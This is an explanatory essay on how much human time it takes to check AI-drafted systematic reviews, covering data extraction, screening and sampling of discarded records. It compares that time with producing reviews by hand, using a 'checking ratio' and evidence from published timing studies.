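# The cost of checking a machine-made systematic review compared with producing one

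## What does it mean to check a machine-made review, and what is its cost compared with?

A systematic review is a study that finds, selects, appraises and combines all the research on a question using a method fixed in advance. Clinical guidelines and public policy often rest on such reviews, so an error in one can affect many people. AI systems can now draft most of the steps in minutes or hours, but people then check the drafts, which also takes time. Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction*, timed a tool that pulls data out of published studies. The tool took 26.6 seconds per study on average, and a person then spent 13 minutes reviewing the output. Extracting the data by hand took 36 minutes.

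Checking here means human work to find and correct errors in an existing output. Some recent systems also include a software agent that reviews the other agents' drafts. Such an agent may well remove errors, but we count only the human time it saves or adds.

### The stages of a review, and what a machine now drafts

Cochrane is an international organisation that produces reviews of health research and publishes a widely used handbook on how to make them. The training slides in its *Collecting data* (2022) list ten steps, from defining the question to updating the finished review. Most of the work is in the steps from searching for studies to writing the report, and several systems published in 2026 produce drafts for all or nearly all of those steps.

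The search produces records, each usually a title and an abstract, and the database query that found them. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI agent proposes the concepts and synonyms, builds the query and, after a researcher has edited it, runs it on three databases.

Screening then selects the records, and later the full papers, that meet the review's inclusion criteria. ReviewPilot gives each record a one-sentence reason and one of five labels, from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) describes AgentSLR, a workflow for reviews of dangerous pathogens. An average of 9,132 articles per pathogen reached its first screening, 1,102 reached full-text screening and 395 reached data extraction. A wrongly included paper can be removed at the next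 stage, but a wrongly excluded one is much harder to recover because it lies among about 8,000 others.

Data extraction copies defined items, such as sample size, dose and results, from each included study into a structured form. The AI's draft is the completed form, and ReviewPilot supplies a quotation from the paper and a page number for each value. Risk-of-bias assessment is a structured judgement of how far a study's design or conduct may have distorted its result. Huang and Lin (2026) automate this judgement in *LUMEN*, using the standard assessment forms for randomised and non-randomised studies.

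Synthesis combines the extracted results into the review's findings, either statistically or in prose. LUMEN proposes an analysis plan, runs the meta-analysis in ordinary statistical software and drafts the manuscript. People still make decisions such as whether to recode an outcome or abandon pooling the studies.

When the review is written up, errors from the earlier stages carry over into the paper. Cruz, Ghanem and colleagues (2026) point out in *PARIS* that a record the search missed cannot reappear in the synthesis. Their system goes from a one-sentence research goal to an exported manuscript, stopping three times for a person to rule on borderline papers, judge whether the collection of studies is adequate, and approve the outline. When they audited two complete runs, they found that counts had changed between agents and that some checkpoint decisions had been delegated or never recorded.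 So a human checkpoint in a system's design is weak evidence that a person did much checking.

### Three strengths of checking

A person can check a draft by reading it for plausibility, by comparing each item with its source, or by doing the task again independently. An example with invented figures shows how much these checks differ. Suppose a trial randomised 120 people, 93 of whom were still taking part at six months. The review needs the six-month number, but the AI system enters 120. Sercombe and colleagues found their tool making this error, reporting the baseline sample as the follow-up sample.

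Using 120 as the sample size instead of 93 also distorts the pooled result. The usual method of pooling average scores weights each study in proportion to its sample size, assuming both arms of the trial shrink by the same proportion and ignoring any allowance for differences between studies. The trial would therefore get 120/93, or about 1.29, times the weight it should, and its standard error would be about 12% too small.

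Someone reading for plausibility looks down the finished table for anything odd, which takes seconds per number. This would catch a sample of 12,000, or a follow-up group larger than the group that started, but not a wrong sample size of 120, which is ordinary for a trial. Peer reviewers, editors and users of reviews usually have the table in front of them but not the source papers. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) write in *Collecting data*, a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, that these readers rarely detect extraction errors.

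Comparison with the source means opening the trial report, finding the passage and seeing whether it supports the entry. That might take a minute or two for our number. Software can shorten the search by supplying the passage, but the passage may not support the value. ReviewPilot marks a value as "verified" when it can find the accompanying quotation in the text of the PDF, and Xue and colleagues are explicit that this establishes only that the words are there. For the entry of 120, the quotation could be the sentence on how many people the trial randomised. The value would then be marked "verified" even though it is wrong, and a checker who relied on the label instead of reading the sentence against the question would miss the error.

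Comparing an extracted field with its source works much less well when the field is blank. The most common error that Sercombe and colleagues saw was a field marked "not specified" when the paper did contain the information. The checker has no passage to compare and must search the paper for one, which is most of the work of extracting data by hand. Similarly, inspecting the records that a search returned will not reveal the ones it missed.

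One of the standards in Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies* requires a light form of source comparison, in which review authors compare the size and direction of the effects in their review with those in the original reports. This is a good way to find a result with its sign flipped, but it could easily miss our 120, because the direction of the effect would be right and its size might be too.

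In independent redoing, a second person takes the six-month number from the paper without having seen the first answer. She writes 93, which differs from the first entry, and somebody decides which is right. When two people work this way, reviewers call it independent duplication, and Cochrane requires it for outcome data. Independent redoing also finds omissions, because the second person hasn't seen what was left blank. It takes the full work of extraction, plus the time to settle differences. An error still survives if both parties make it, for instance if both take 120 from the abstract because 93 appears only in a flow chart.

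Some evidence on the trade-off between the two stronger forms of checking comes from people checking other people's work. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*, a methodological review, describes a comparison by Buscemi and colleagues on 30 randomised trials. Independent extraction by two people had an error rate 21.7 percentage points lower than extraction by one person with verification by another, but took 49 minutes longer on average. The pooled results hardly differed in any of the six meta-analyses, which suggests that many of the extra errors mattered little in those reviews.

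"A human verified the AI's output" could mean anything from a glance at a table to a full second extraction. In *PRISMA-LLM*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) propose a reporting framework that would require a review to state the degree of human verification. Where that verification is limited, they expect stronger evidence that the system works.

### The checking ratio

The comparison between checking and producing fits into one number:

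$$\text{checking ratio} = \frac{\text{human time to check and correct an output}}{\text{human time to produce it by hand}}$$

If the ratio of checking time to production time is below 1, checking takes less time. For example, 13 minutes of checking against 36 minutes of production gives a ratio of about 0.36. The same 13 minutes can give quite different ratios, depending on the production time used for comparison.

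The ratio depends heavily on who would otherwise extract the data. It is 0.36 if the alternative is one person working alone. If two people would extract independently, they would take at least 72 minutes, and the ratio falls to 0.18 or less. (*Methodological Standards for Conducting High-Quality Systematic Reviews* puts the time for two extractors at nearly double that for one.) The team with two extractors appears to save about an hour per study, but 36 minutes of that come from dropping the second person, which the team could have done without AI, with a loss of accuracy. The fairest baseline is the practice that the AI and its checker would replace, at the standard of care the review needs.

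A team can also keep one human extractor and replace the other with AI. Sercombe and colleagues suggest using their tool this way when a team lacks the money or time for a second person. The human time then cannot fall much below half of what two people would need, however fast or accurate the tool becomes.

The cost of checking should include correction and set-up, but studies differ in whether they count them. The 13 minutes are the time a person took to review the output, with no separate figure for correcting it. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* reports a user study in which two participants each extracted data from five studies by hand and had to "verify and correct" the AI's extractions from five more, so their times for the AI-assisted work include corrections.

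The amount of repair needed varies by stage. In *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis*, Clark, Barton and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 studies that compared AI with human reviewers. The median error rate was 14% for data extraction and 27% for risk-of-bias judgements, and AI-designed searches missed a median of 91% of the relevant studies. The review's search ended in January 2025, so these rates describe models that are now old. The differences between stages may still hold even if the rates have changed, but confirming that would require new measurements.

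Set-up time is easier to overlook. Sercombe and colleagues went through five versions of their instructions to the tool, testing changes on dummy manuscripts, but did not report how long this took. If it took five hours, it would add 15 minutes per study across the 20 studies in their test, raising the ratio from 0.36 to 0.78. Across 200 studies, it would add a minute and a half per study, and the ratio would be 0.40. Extraction by hand also needs preparation (Cochrane requires review teams to pilot their data collection forms), so only the extra set-up time should count.

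A team that checks nothing has a checking ratio of zero, so the ratio means little without some account of the errors that remain. Work done by hand contains errors too. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, the protocol for a randomised trial, cites an estimated error rate of roughly 30% for one person extracting data alone, where any small discrepancy from the reference counted as an error. The 14% above rests on a different definition of an error, so the two figures don't show that machines are better. A sensible comparison holds the remaining errors equal on both sides, or at least reports them.

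Zabaleta and Lin looked at 118 papers that were purely positive overall about a language model for review work, and 52% of them still reported that the workflow missed a reliability or performance requirement for its intended use. If the requirement is strict, the checking has to be thorough enough to meet it, which raises the cost of checking relative to the cost of production.

### Why machine run time hardly matters

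Published comparisons often set the machine's hours against the human's. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* reports that AgentSLR took 20 hours per pathogen, against an estimated 385 hours of human labour, and presents this as a 19.3-fold gain in efficiency, provided the quality is adequate. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping* reports about 10 hours for the AI and about 116 for people working in duplicate, and recommends that a person verify the AI's results. Both AI figures measure running time that needs no one present.

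The scarce input is human time. In the extraction example, a tool that answered instantly would save a further 26.6 seconds out of nearly 13 and a half minutes. A tool ten times slower would take up no more of the reviewer's time if she did something else while it ran. Applying the ratio of 0.36 to AgentSLR's 385 hours would leave 139 hours of checking and reduce the 19-fold gain to less than threefold. The ratio comes from a different task and a different tool, so this only illustrates how much leaving out checking time can inflate a headline number.

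Huang and Lin put the median cost of running LUMEN at $22.65 per review, with run times of up to 10.8 hours. They note that this cost excludes the researcher's time for framing the question, validating the outputs and interpreting the results. The metabolic phenotyping study priced its 116 human hours at about $2,000, based on the minimum wage. At that rate, LUMEN's median cost would cover around 80 minutes of a person's time. Run time affects how soon a review can appear, which matters in an epidemic, but it gives almost no indication of how much human work the review still needs.

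### Scalable oversight and the generation–verification gap

AI safety researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods of supervising AI work that people could not easily do or fully inspect themselves. These methods rely on a generation–verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a correct answer and checking whether a given answer is correct. A hard Sudoku, for example, may take an hour to solve but a minute to check. Systematic reviews are useful for measuring this gap because their steps are written down and people already do them by hand, so researchers can time both the checking and the work it would replace.

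## What does a review cost when people make it and people check it?

The cost of a conventional review is usually given in weeks and dollars, but the checking ratio is calculated from hours. *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* (Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, 2025) puts the average review at 67 weeks and more than $140,000. *Toward Automated Data Extraction According to Tabular Data Structure* (2021), by Holub, Hardy and Kallmes, who work for a company that makes review software, gives up to 16 months and $141,000 in labour. Both papers cite earlier research for these numbers. The dollar figures are so close that they probably come from the same study, in which case the second doesn't confirm the first.

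The 67 weeks are elapsed time, so a week counts the same whether a team spent five hours on the review or fifty. Teams presumably spend some weeks waiting for papers, co-authors or referees.

The dollar figure should be closer to hours worked, but it looks too high given how long individual stages take. Holub and colleagues put data extraction at 20% of the total time. At an invented labour cost of $70 an hour, $141,000 pays for about 2,000 hours, so extraction would take 400 of them. In a trial described below, two people extracting independently needed a combined 142 minutes per study, so 400 hours would cover about 170 studies. The three reviews that Helms Andersen and colleagues used in their own experiment had 10, 11 and 39 studies. Real extraction includes work that the trial left out, such as writing to authors for missing numbers, but probably not enough to explain a gap this large.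 The $141,000 may have been calculated from calendar time, as if people had spent all of it working on the review.

Figures in hours are a safer baseline. For example, the metabolic phenotyping study reports 116 hours for people working in duplicate. Person-hour data from Norway appear later, with the savings on whole reviews.

### Checking was already part of the work

Some of the hours in a conventional review are spent on checking. For example, two people often screen each record separately. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies*, a randomised trial on Cochrane's online crowd platform, measured what the second person adds. Participants screened 100 abstracts each, and the researchers compared their decisions with two published reviews. One person missed 13% of the relevant studies, and two people missed 3%. If two people made their mistakes independently,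 and a record stayed in whenever either of them kept it, they would miss 0.13 × 0.13, or about 1.7%. The actual figure may be higher because some relevant abstracts are hard for everybody.

The two standard ways to extract data are independent duplication and single extraction with verification, in which one person fills in the form and another checks it. The US Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, asks for independent duplication of "quantitative and other critical data". According to *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, the institute's committee did not require this for every item because little was known about the trade-off between accuracy and efficiency.

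Many teams do less. *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions* examined 24 reviews of devices that monitor patients at home. In 67% of them, at least two people had screened studies independently, but fewer than half reported that two people had extracted the data independently. In one review that did not report this, somebody had swapped the numbers of hospital admissions between the two arms of a trial. Correcting the swap moved the pooled risk ratio only from 0.73 to 0.78, but it revealed hidden disagreement between the studies, raising I², the share of the variation between them that chance does not explain, from 0 to 46%.

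### Two experiments on verification and independent duplication

In the small comparison by Buscemi and colleagues, four people extracted data for a single review topic, and independent duplication took 49 minutes longer than single extraction with verification. The protocol for the later Data Abstraction Assistant trial gives the extra time as about 50%, which would mean roughly 100 minutes for single extraction with verification and roughly 150 for independent duplication.

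The two arrangements agreed only 28% of the time, so the choice of reference data for judging errors mattered a good deal. Buscemi and colleagues used one reviewer's extraction, verified by an experienced statistician. These reference data were themselves produced by a form of single extraction with verification, so they could contain errors too.

It is also unclear how many more errors verification left than independent duplication did. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* gives the difference as 21.7 percentage points, while the later trial's protocol describes it as about 20% more errors. If independent duplication had an error rate of 15%, verification would have a rate of about 37% if the difference is in percentage points, but only about 18% if it is relative. The relative reading is more likely, because the methodological review attributes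 the difference mainly to inaccurate values and gives 52.9% for these alone. A 52.9-point difference in one kind of error is hard to fit inside a total difference of 21.7 points, whereas relative differences don't have to add up.

*Develop, Test, and Disseminate a New Technology to Modernize Data Abstraction* (Li, 2025) describes the later experiment, which tested Data Abstraction Assistant, a program that displays the paper beside the extraction form and lets the extractor link each entry to its source passage. In each of 26 pairs, one person had authored at least three published reviews and the other was less experienced. Every pair extracted data from six articles, two under each of three arrangements, in random order.

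In two of the arrangements, the less experienced person filled in the form and the more experienced person checked it, and could change any answer or discuss it with the other. The pair used the program in only one of these two. In the third arrangement, both people extracted the data separately, without the program, and then agreed on a final version. The researchers compared the results with an answer key made by two experienced reviewers, counting both missing and incorrect entries as errors.

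In the conference abstract *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, Saldanha, Smith and colleagues report that the forms had a median of 121 items per study. Each pair's combined time averaged about 90 minutes per study for either type of verification and 142 minutes for independent duplication. Participants recorded their own times.

The published results, in *A randomized trial provided new evidence on the accuracy and efficiency* (2019), differ somewhat from those in the conference abstract. The error rates were 17% for verification with the program, 16% for ordinary verification and 15% for independent duplication. Verification with the program took 46 minutes less than independent duplication, but 20 minutes more than ordinary verification (95% confidence interval 1 to 40). Adding the two differences makes ordinary verification about 66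 minutes faster than independent duplication, compared with 52 minutes in the abstract. If independent duplication took 142 minutes, as in the abstract, ordinary verification took about 76 minutes.

Links to the source did not reduce the total time spent by the extractor and the checker. The links may have saved the checker less time than the extractor spent making them. An AI system that supplies quotations would make the links itself, so we can't tell from this result whether such quotations help a checker.

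### What a person's check costs, and what it misses

These totals include the first extraction, so we have to work out the cost of the check. Let $e$ be the minutes one person needs to extract the data, $v$ the minutes another needs to verify and correct them, and $a$ the minutes a pair needs to settle its differences after independent duplication. Using the conference figures, and assuming that both people extract at the same speed:

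$$e + v = 90 \qquad\qquad 2e + a = 142$$

There are three unknowns and only two equations, so the answer depends on how long the pairs spent settling differences. The table gives the answer for three possible values of that time, then again using the 76-minute total.

| Minutes settling differences | Minutes for one extraction | Check, if verification totals 90 minutes | Check, if verification totals 76 minutes |
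|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 19 (ratio 0.27) | 5 (ratio 0.07) |
| 20 | 61 | 29 (ratio 0.48) | 15 (ratio 0.25) |
| 40 | 51 | 39 (ratio 0.76) | 25 (ratio 0.49) |

Five minutes is too short to check 121 entries against a paper, so settling differences must have taken some time if the 76-minute total is right. If it took 20 minutes, checking takes roughly a quarter to a half as long as extracting. *Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* allows a more direct estimate, since three reviewers each extracted data from 25 trials and verified the data from another 25. Its timings are discussed with those for checking AI extraction.

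Sercombe and colleagues' times give a ratio of 0.36 for AI output, which falls inside this range. If that comparison holds, checking a machine's extraction takes about the same fraction of the time needed to extract by hand as checking a colleague's does. The saving comes from not paying a person for the first extraction.

An error rate of 16% on a form with 121 items is about 19 errors per article, and 15% is about 18. The pairs who worked independently therefore spent around an extra hour to end up with one fewer error. That may be worthwhile for the main outcome, but it is hard to justify for the rest of the form. This roughly matches the 2019 publication's suggestion to reserve independent duplication for complex items.

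Neither arrangement removed most of the errors. *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?*, by E, Saldanha and colleagues, examined what each person entered in the independent arrangement and found errors in 21% of items from less experienced people and 19% from more experienced people. Less experienced people also did the first extraction in the verification arrangements, where the final error rate without the program was 16%. The check therefore seems to have removed only about a quarter of the errors. This compares different arrangements and counts any difference from the answer key as an error, so the true share of important errors caught could be higher or lower.

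A newer randomised trial found a somewhat larger effect. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 100 participants extract data on harmful side effects and then cross-check the data. The share of studies with errors fell from about 65% to 45% for drug trials and from about 60% to 40% for trials of other treatments, a reduction of roughly a third. These rates can't be compared with the 16% above, which is per item. Tang and colleagues considered the remaining errors serious enough to suggest that reviewers consider a third extraction.

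Errors at this level do not usually change a review's conclusions. The protocol cites work by Jones and colleagues, who found extraction errors in 20 of 42 reviews. The errors changed the pooled results in all 20 reviews but did not change any of their conclusions. Still, AI-assisted extraction that only matched ordinary human practice would leave errors in about one item in six, the rate that practice produced in the randomised trial.

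### Why checking an AI's extraction may be different

The simplest way to apply this benchmark to AI is to remove the time people spend on the first extraction and keep the time they spend on the check. With 20 minutes for settling differences, the human work would fall from 90 minutes per article to 29, or from 76 to 15. This assumes that a check works equally well whether a person or an AI produced the draft.

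When one person extracts the data and another verifies them, two people work through the paper. If an AI does the extraction, only the verifier does, and she may read little beyond the passages the tool supplies. A person extracting data can notice things the form doesn't cover, such as two articles that seem to describe the same patients, and use that knowledge later when judging risk of bias or interpreting the results. If nobody reads the paper closely during extraction, somebody may have to do so later, and that time would be counted under another stage.

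The checkers in the trial could also talk to the person who had filled in the form. Suppose a checker asks why the six-month sample size is 120 when the flow chart shows 93. If the extractor says she thought she should enter the number randomised, the team can correct the entry, reword the form and look for the same mistake in the other studies she extracted. An AI system will also answer the question, but its explanation is another output to check and may not describe how it arrived at the entry.

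People and AI tools may also make different mistakes. For outcome data, E and colleagues put omissions at 45% and incorrect entries at 5%, so a person checking human work is mostly looking for gaps. Helms Andersen and colleagues ran two AI tools, Elicit and ChatGPT, on 30 articles in July 2024. They classed 7 of the 180 answers as confabulations, and 5 of those contained values that appeared nowhere in the paper. A person copying from a page can easily take the wrong number, but has little reason to invent one. Checking an invented value takes as long as checking a blank field, because there is no passage to compare it with.

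Those tools are now old, and omissions are common in AI-assisted work too. *Artificial intelligence assisted data extraction* reports incorrect data in 9.0% of cases when people worked with AI and 11.0% without it, and missed items were the most frequent error in both. The kinds of mistakes may therefore differ less than the invented values suggest.

The benchmark also depends on who checks the work. In the randomised trial, the checker was always the more experienced member of the pair. E and colleagues found that more experienced people had about half the odds of an error on outcome data (odds ratio 0.53). A team that gives the AI's draft to its most junior member should expect a weaker check than the one in the trial, and quite possibly a slower one.

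## How long does it take to check an AI's searching and screening?

Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 records for a review, keeps 300 and discards 9,700. A person can check one of the 300 by comparing its abstract with the inclusion criteria, which takes perhaps 15 seconds. The discarded records are harder to check, because the team needs to know that almost none of the 9,700 are relevant.

It takes little time to check the papers an AI included, and a few studies have timed a similar task. But checking the papers it excluded can take nearly as long as screening by hand, and most published timings don't include that work.

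### Two user studies that timed screening

*Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* introduced TrialMind, a system built on GPT-4 that drafts searches, ranks records and extracts data. In its user study, two participants each worked on four reviews, picking the 10 records most likely to be relevant from 100 candidates per review. TrialMind had ranked the candidates for two of the reviews, and the other two lists were unranked.

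With ranked lists, the participants took 44.2% less time, a ratio of 0.56. Their recall was 71.4% higher in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 0.35 to 0.60. The whole gain came from two of the four reviews, as recall in the other two was the same with and without the ranking.

Picking 10 records out of 100 leaves out the hard part of screening. Someone with a ranked list can read down from the top and stop after ten good candidates, without deciding whether the record in 60th place might be relevant too. In a real review, nobody knows how many relevant studies there are, so reviewers can't stop at a set number. The 44.2% measures how much faster people find good candidates, and it includes little or no checking of the records the AI ranked low.

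*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, larger study by several of the same researchers. It tested LEADS, a fairly small language model that they had trained on data from published reviews. Fifteen clinicians each chose 10 out of 30 records for each of ten review topics in their own specialties. For half the topics, they could see LEADS's ranking, its judgement on each inclusion criterion and its reasons.

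The average time per topic fell from 580 to 449 seconds, a ratio of 0.77, so most of the work remained. Recall rose from 0.78 to 0.81. The published article reports a time saving of 20.8%, but the two times give 22.6%, which is also the figure in the preprint by Wang and colleagues.

Part of the reason may be that a third of each list had to be selected anyway, which left few records to skip. Wang and colleagues expect the savings to grow with longer lists, and suggest screening thousands of records as a more realistic test. That seems plausible for finding relevant records, but a longer list also has more rejected records, and somebody has to decide how many of those rejections to trust.

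LEADS appeared to help most on topics that took people more than 900 seconds, where recall was 0.89 with LEADS and 0.76 without it. This is only weak evidence that LEADS helps more on hard topics, because the researchers grouped topics by how long people took, and LEADS itself changed that time. The topics in that group with LEADS may have been harder or easier than the ones without it.

Both studies also timed data extraction. With TrialMind, the two participants spent 63.4% less time verifying and correcting the AI's extractions than extracting by hand, a ratio of 0.37, and accuracy was 23.5% higher. With LEADS, two researchers each handled 90 trial publications and four kinds of extraction task. Their average time per task fell from 113.9 to 83.3 seconds, a ratio of 0.73, and accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.85.

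The quality of the drafts could explain why one ratio is twice the other. Annotators found LEADS's unaided output about 66% accurate for study characteristics and 57% accurate for trial results. TrialMind was 72% to 83% accurate on the items in reviews' study tables, depending on the type of cancer treatment. But each study had only two people, so differences between the people in the two studies would explain the gap just as well.

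The researchers who used LEADS said they had to check its drafts, but the drafts helped them find the right place in the paper. Without LEADS, they spent much of their time reading the whole paper. LEADS saved the least time on study characteristics, which are often in the abstract and easy to find without it.

### Fewer records and fewer hours

Most research on AI screening measures how many records reviewers can skip, not how much time they save. Barragán, Ortiz Bonett and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Resources for the Screening of Titles and Abstracts*, reviewed 174 studies and found that evaluations mostly compared a tool with past human decisions. The most common measure of usefulness was "work saved over sampling", which is the share of records a reviewer can leave unread at a given recall, minus the share she could skip by reading in random order. At 95% recall, for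 example, reading in random order would let her skip 5% of the records, so a tool that lets her skip 60% scores 55%.

Skipping a record saves the average reading time only if the remaining records take no longer than average to read. Steijger, Thissen and colleagues (2026) provide some of the few data on this in *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening*. ASReview is free software that learns from each decision a reviewer makes and moves the records most likely to be relevant to the top of the list. The team had already screened 4,690 records by hand for a review on dementia care, which took 19 hours, or about 14.6 seconds per record. The person who had done most of that work then screened the records again with two configurations of ASReview.

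| | Records read | Hours | Seconds per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 4,690 | 19 | 14.6 |
| ASReview, default settings | 830 (17.7%) | 4.3 (23%) | 18.7 |
| ASReview, custom settings | 798 (17.0%) | 5.5 (29%) | 24.8 |

With the custom settings, the reviewer read about 17% of the records but spent 29% of the time manual screening took, probably because records at the top of a ranked list are close to the topic and need some thought, while many of the others are obviously irrelevant from the title. The reviewer already knew the literature by the second and third rounds, which should have made them faster. Different programs tracked the time for manual and AI-assisted screening, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the percentage reduction in records read probably overstates the percentage of time saved.

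Setting up the model can remove much of the remaining saving. Homiar, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model*, tested GPT-4o on a living review, which is updated as new studies appear. People had already screened the 11,939 records in the test set. If the model had screened them first, people would have had to read only 3,004, a reduction of 75%, and the model would not have discarded any study included in the final review. Homiar and colleagues put the reduction at about 66% after allowing for the 1,045 records that people screened to develop the prompts.

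Developing the prompts also took three months, which the reported savings don't include. People would still have had to read 35 of the 167 records in the first update and 48 of the 334 in the second, so the prompts would have saved them from reading 418. Reading those would take about 1.7 hours at 14.6 seconds each, or 7 hours at a minute each. Presumably nobody worked on the prompts full time for three months, but updates of this size would take years to make up for even a week spent developing them. The original screening saved far more, 8,935 records (about 36 hours at the faster speed), and a team that applied ready-made prompts to a large new search would get that saving.

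A UK government comparison also timed study selection, and its hours appear with the evidence on synthesis.

### What a false inclusion costs

AI systems that are cautious about discarding records pass many irrelevant ones. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) repeated a review on the economic burden of pancreatic cancer using the commercial review platform Nested Knowledge. The search produced 1,359 records. The AI passed 251 abstracts, while the original review, done by people alone, had passed 89.

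Staff then reviewed the AI's decisions and rejected 192 of the 251 abstracts it had included. They kept 59, so by their standard fewer than one in four inclusions were right. Rejecting 192 abstracts at 14.6 seconds each takes about 47 minutes, while screening all 1,359 records by hand at that speed takes five and a half hours. The AI's mistakes therefore take relatively little time to correct if people catch them at this stage.

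The AI's wrong inclusions take up a lot of time if people don't remove them before retrieving the full papers. If the team had fetched all 251 papers and spent ten minutes on each full text, an assumed but reasonable figure, the 192 irrelevant ones would have taken 32 hours, about six times as long as screening every abstract by hand. An hour spent reviewing the AI's inclusions before anyone retrieves the papers is probably the most useful hour in the whole process.

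The same case shows how much work it takes to check the AI's exclusions. Of the 85 papers the review took forward, only 59 came from the AI's inclusions. The other 26 presumably came from records that people had screened to train the model and records that the AI had rejected but a human screener had kept. The team could recover those rejected records because a person had screened every record alongside the AI, which replaced only the second of two human screeners. Even so, Wang-Silvanto and colleagues found that the process had lost four eligible abstracts.

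At the next stage, the AI made the opposite mistake and excluded too many papers. The platform had no function for screening full texts, so the team asked the AI to find each inclusion criterion in a paper and counted the paper as included if it found all of them. The AI included 17 papers this way, while the original review had included 61. Someone who checked only those 17 could have confirmed that all of them were relevant without learning that 44 others were missing.

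### How large a sample of the discarded pile does a checker need?

One way to check an AI's screening is to have a person review every decision. In *Safety and Efficacy of Vaccination During Lactation*, Mulleners, Juncker and colleagues (2025) did this after GPT-4 scored each record that had passed a first human screening. For a search that no one has screened yet, such a check would take about as long as screening by hand (a checking ratio close to 1), unless the AI's reasons make each abstract faster to judge.

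Checking a random sample is less work. In the earlier example, the AI discarded 9,700 records and kept 300. If 95 of those 300 are relevant and the team wants to be 95% confident that recall is at least 95%, the checker has to rule out six or more missed studies. Missing five would put recall at 95/100, which just meets the target, but missing six would lower it to 95/101, or 94.1%.

Let $f$ be the share of the pile that she reads, chosen at random, and let $m$ be the number of missed studies she has to rule out. Each missed study has a chance of $1 - f$ of staying outside her sample, so the chance that all of them stay outside is about $(1-f)^m$. If she finds nothing relevant, she can rule out $m$ missed studies once that chance is 5% or less:

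$$(1-f)^m \le 0.05 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad f \ge 1 - 0.05^{1/m}$$

With $m = 6$, $f$ is 0.39. She has to read about 39% of the pile, or some 3,800 records, and find nothing relevant in any of them. (Seven or more missed studies would be even less likely to escape, so ruling out six covers those cases too.)

Smaller reviews need larger samples. If the AI found only 19 relevant studies, missing one gives a recall of 19/20, or 95%, but missing two gives 19/21, or 90.5%. With $m = 2$, the sample rises to 78% of the pile. The table shows how the checking time changes with the number of relevant studies found, using the 14.6 seconds per record from the dementia review.

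| Relevant studies found | Missed studies to rule out | Share of pile to read | Records | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2 | 78% | 7,531 | 30.5 |
| 45 | 3 | 63% | 6,126 | 24.8 |
| 95 | 6 | 39% | 3,813 | 15.4 |
| 190 | 11 | 24% | 2,313 | 9.4 |
| 380 | 21 | 13% | 1,290 | 5.2 |

Reading all 9,700 records would take about 39 hours. The share a checker needs to read depends on the number of relevant studies and hardly at all on the size of the pile, so a pile ten times larger would need a sample ten times larger. An opinion poll of 1,000 people works about as well for a large country as for a small one because it estimates a proportion, whereas the checker is trying to show that a handful of particular records don't exist.

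For a review with 95 relevant studies, the checker reads the 300 inclusions and 3,813 exclusions, out of 10,000 records that one person would otherwise have screened, so the checking ratio is 0.41. With 19 relevant studies, it is 0.78. These ratios don't depend on reading speed, provided that inclusions and exclusions take equally long to read. If two people would otherwise have screened the records independently, the ratios fall to about 0.21 and 0.39.

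The team could easily have to screen more records than this, because a 39% sample is enough only if it contains no relevant ones. If the team finds one, it adds that study to the review, but the find is also evidence that there are more. The required sample then rises to about 52% of the pile, or roughly 5,000 records. This will happen often even when the AI has done well. If the AI missed only two studies, a recall of 98%, a 39% sample would still contain at least one of them 63% of the time.

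Human checkers also miss relevant studies. In the crowd experiment on abstract screening, one person missed 13% of them. A checker with that error rate would need to read 45% of the pile instead of 39%, because she catches a study the AI missed only if it is in her sample and she recognises it as relevant.

The 95% recall target may be too strict as a comparison, because one person screening alone reached only 87% in that experiment and isn't asked to prove her recall. If the AI only has to match her, the checker of a review with 95 relevant studies has to rule out 15 missed studies instead of 6. A clean sample of 18% of the pile would then be enough, which is about 1,760 records and seven hours of work. Teams replacing a single screener can reasonably use this lower figure, but not teams whose readers expect two independent screeners, who missed 3% in the same experiment.

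### When can a reviewer stop reading?

*Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) makes the sampling argument for tools like ASReview. A person using these tools reads from the top of a list that the software keeps reordering, and must decide when the remaining records aren't worth reading. The paper's method interrupts the ranked reading, draws records at random from the rest, and tests after each one whether recall could still be below the target.

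For $r$ relevant studies found before the sampling starts, and none found during it, the number of missed studies to rule out at a 95% target is

$$m = \left\lfloor \frac{r}{0.95} - r + 1 \right\rfloor$$

which gives 6 for 95 studies and 2 for 19. They then use the hypergeometric distribution, the exact formula for drawing from a finite pile without putting anything back. For piles this large, $(1-f)^m$ is very close to it.

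Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated their method on datasets from past reviews. The random-sampling version saved an average of 15% of the reading and fell short of 95% recall in 3.29% of runs. A second version treats the most recently read part of the ranked list as if it were the random sample. Those records should be at least as likely to be relevant as the unread ones, so this version is cautious. It saved 17% of the reading and fell short in 0.95% of runs.

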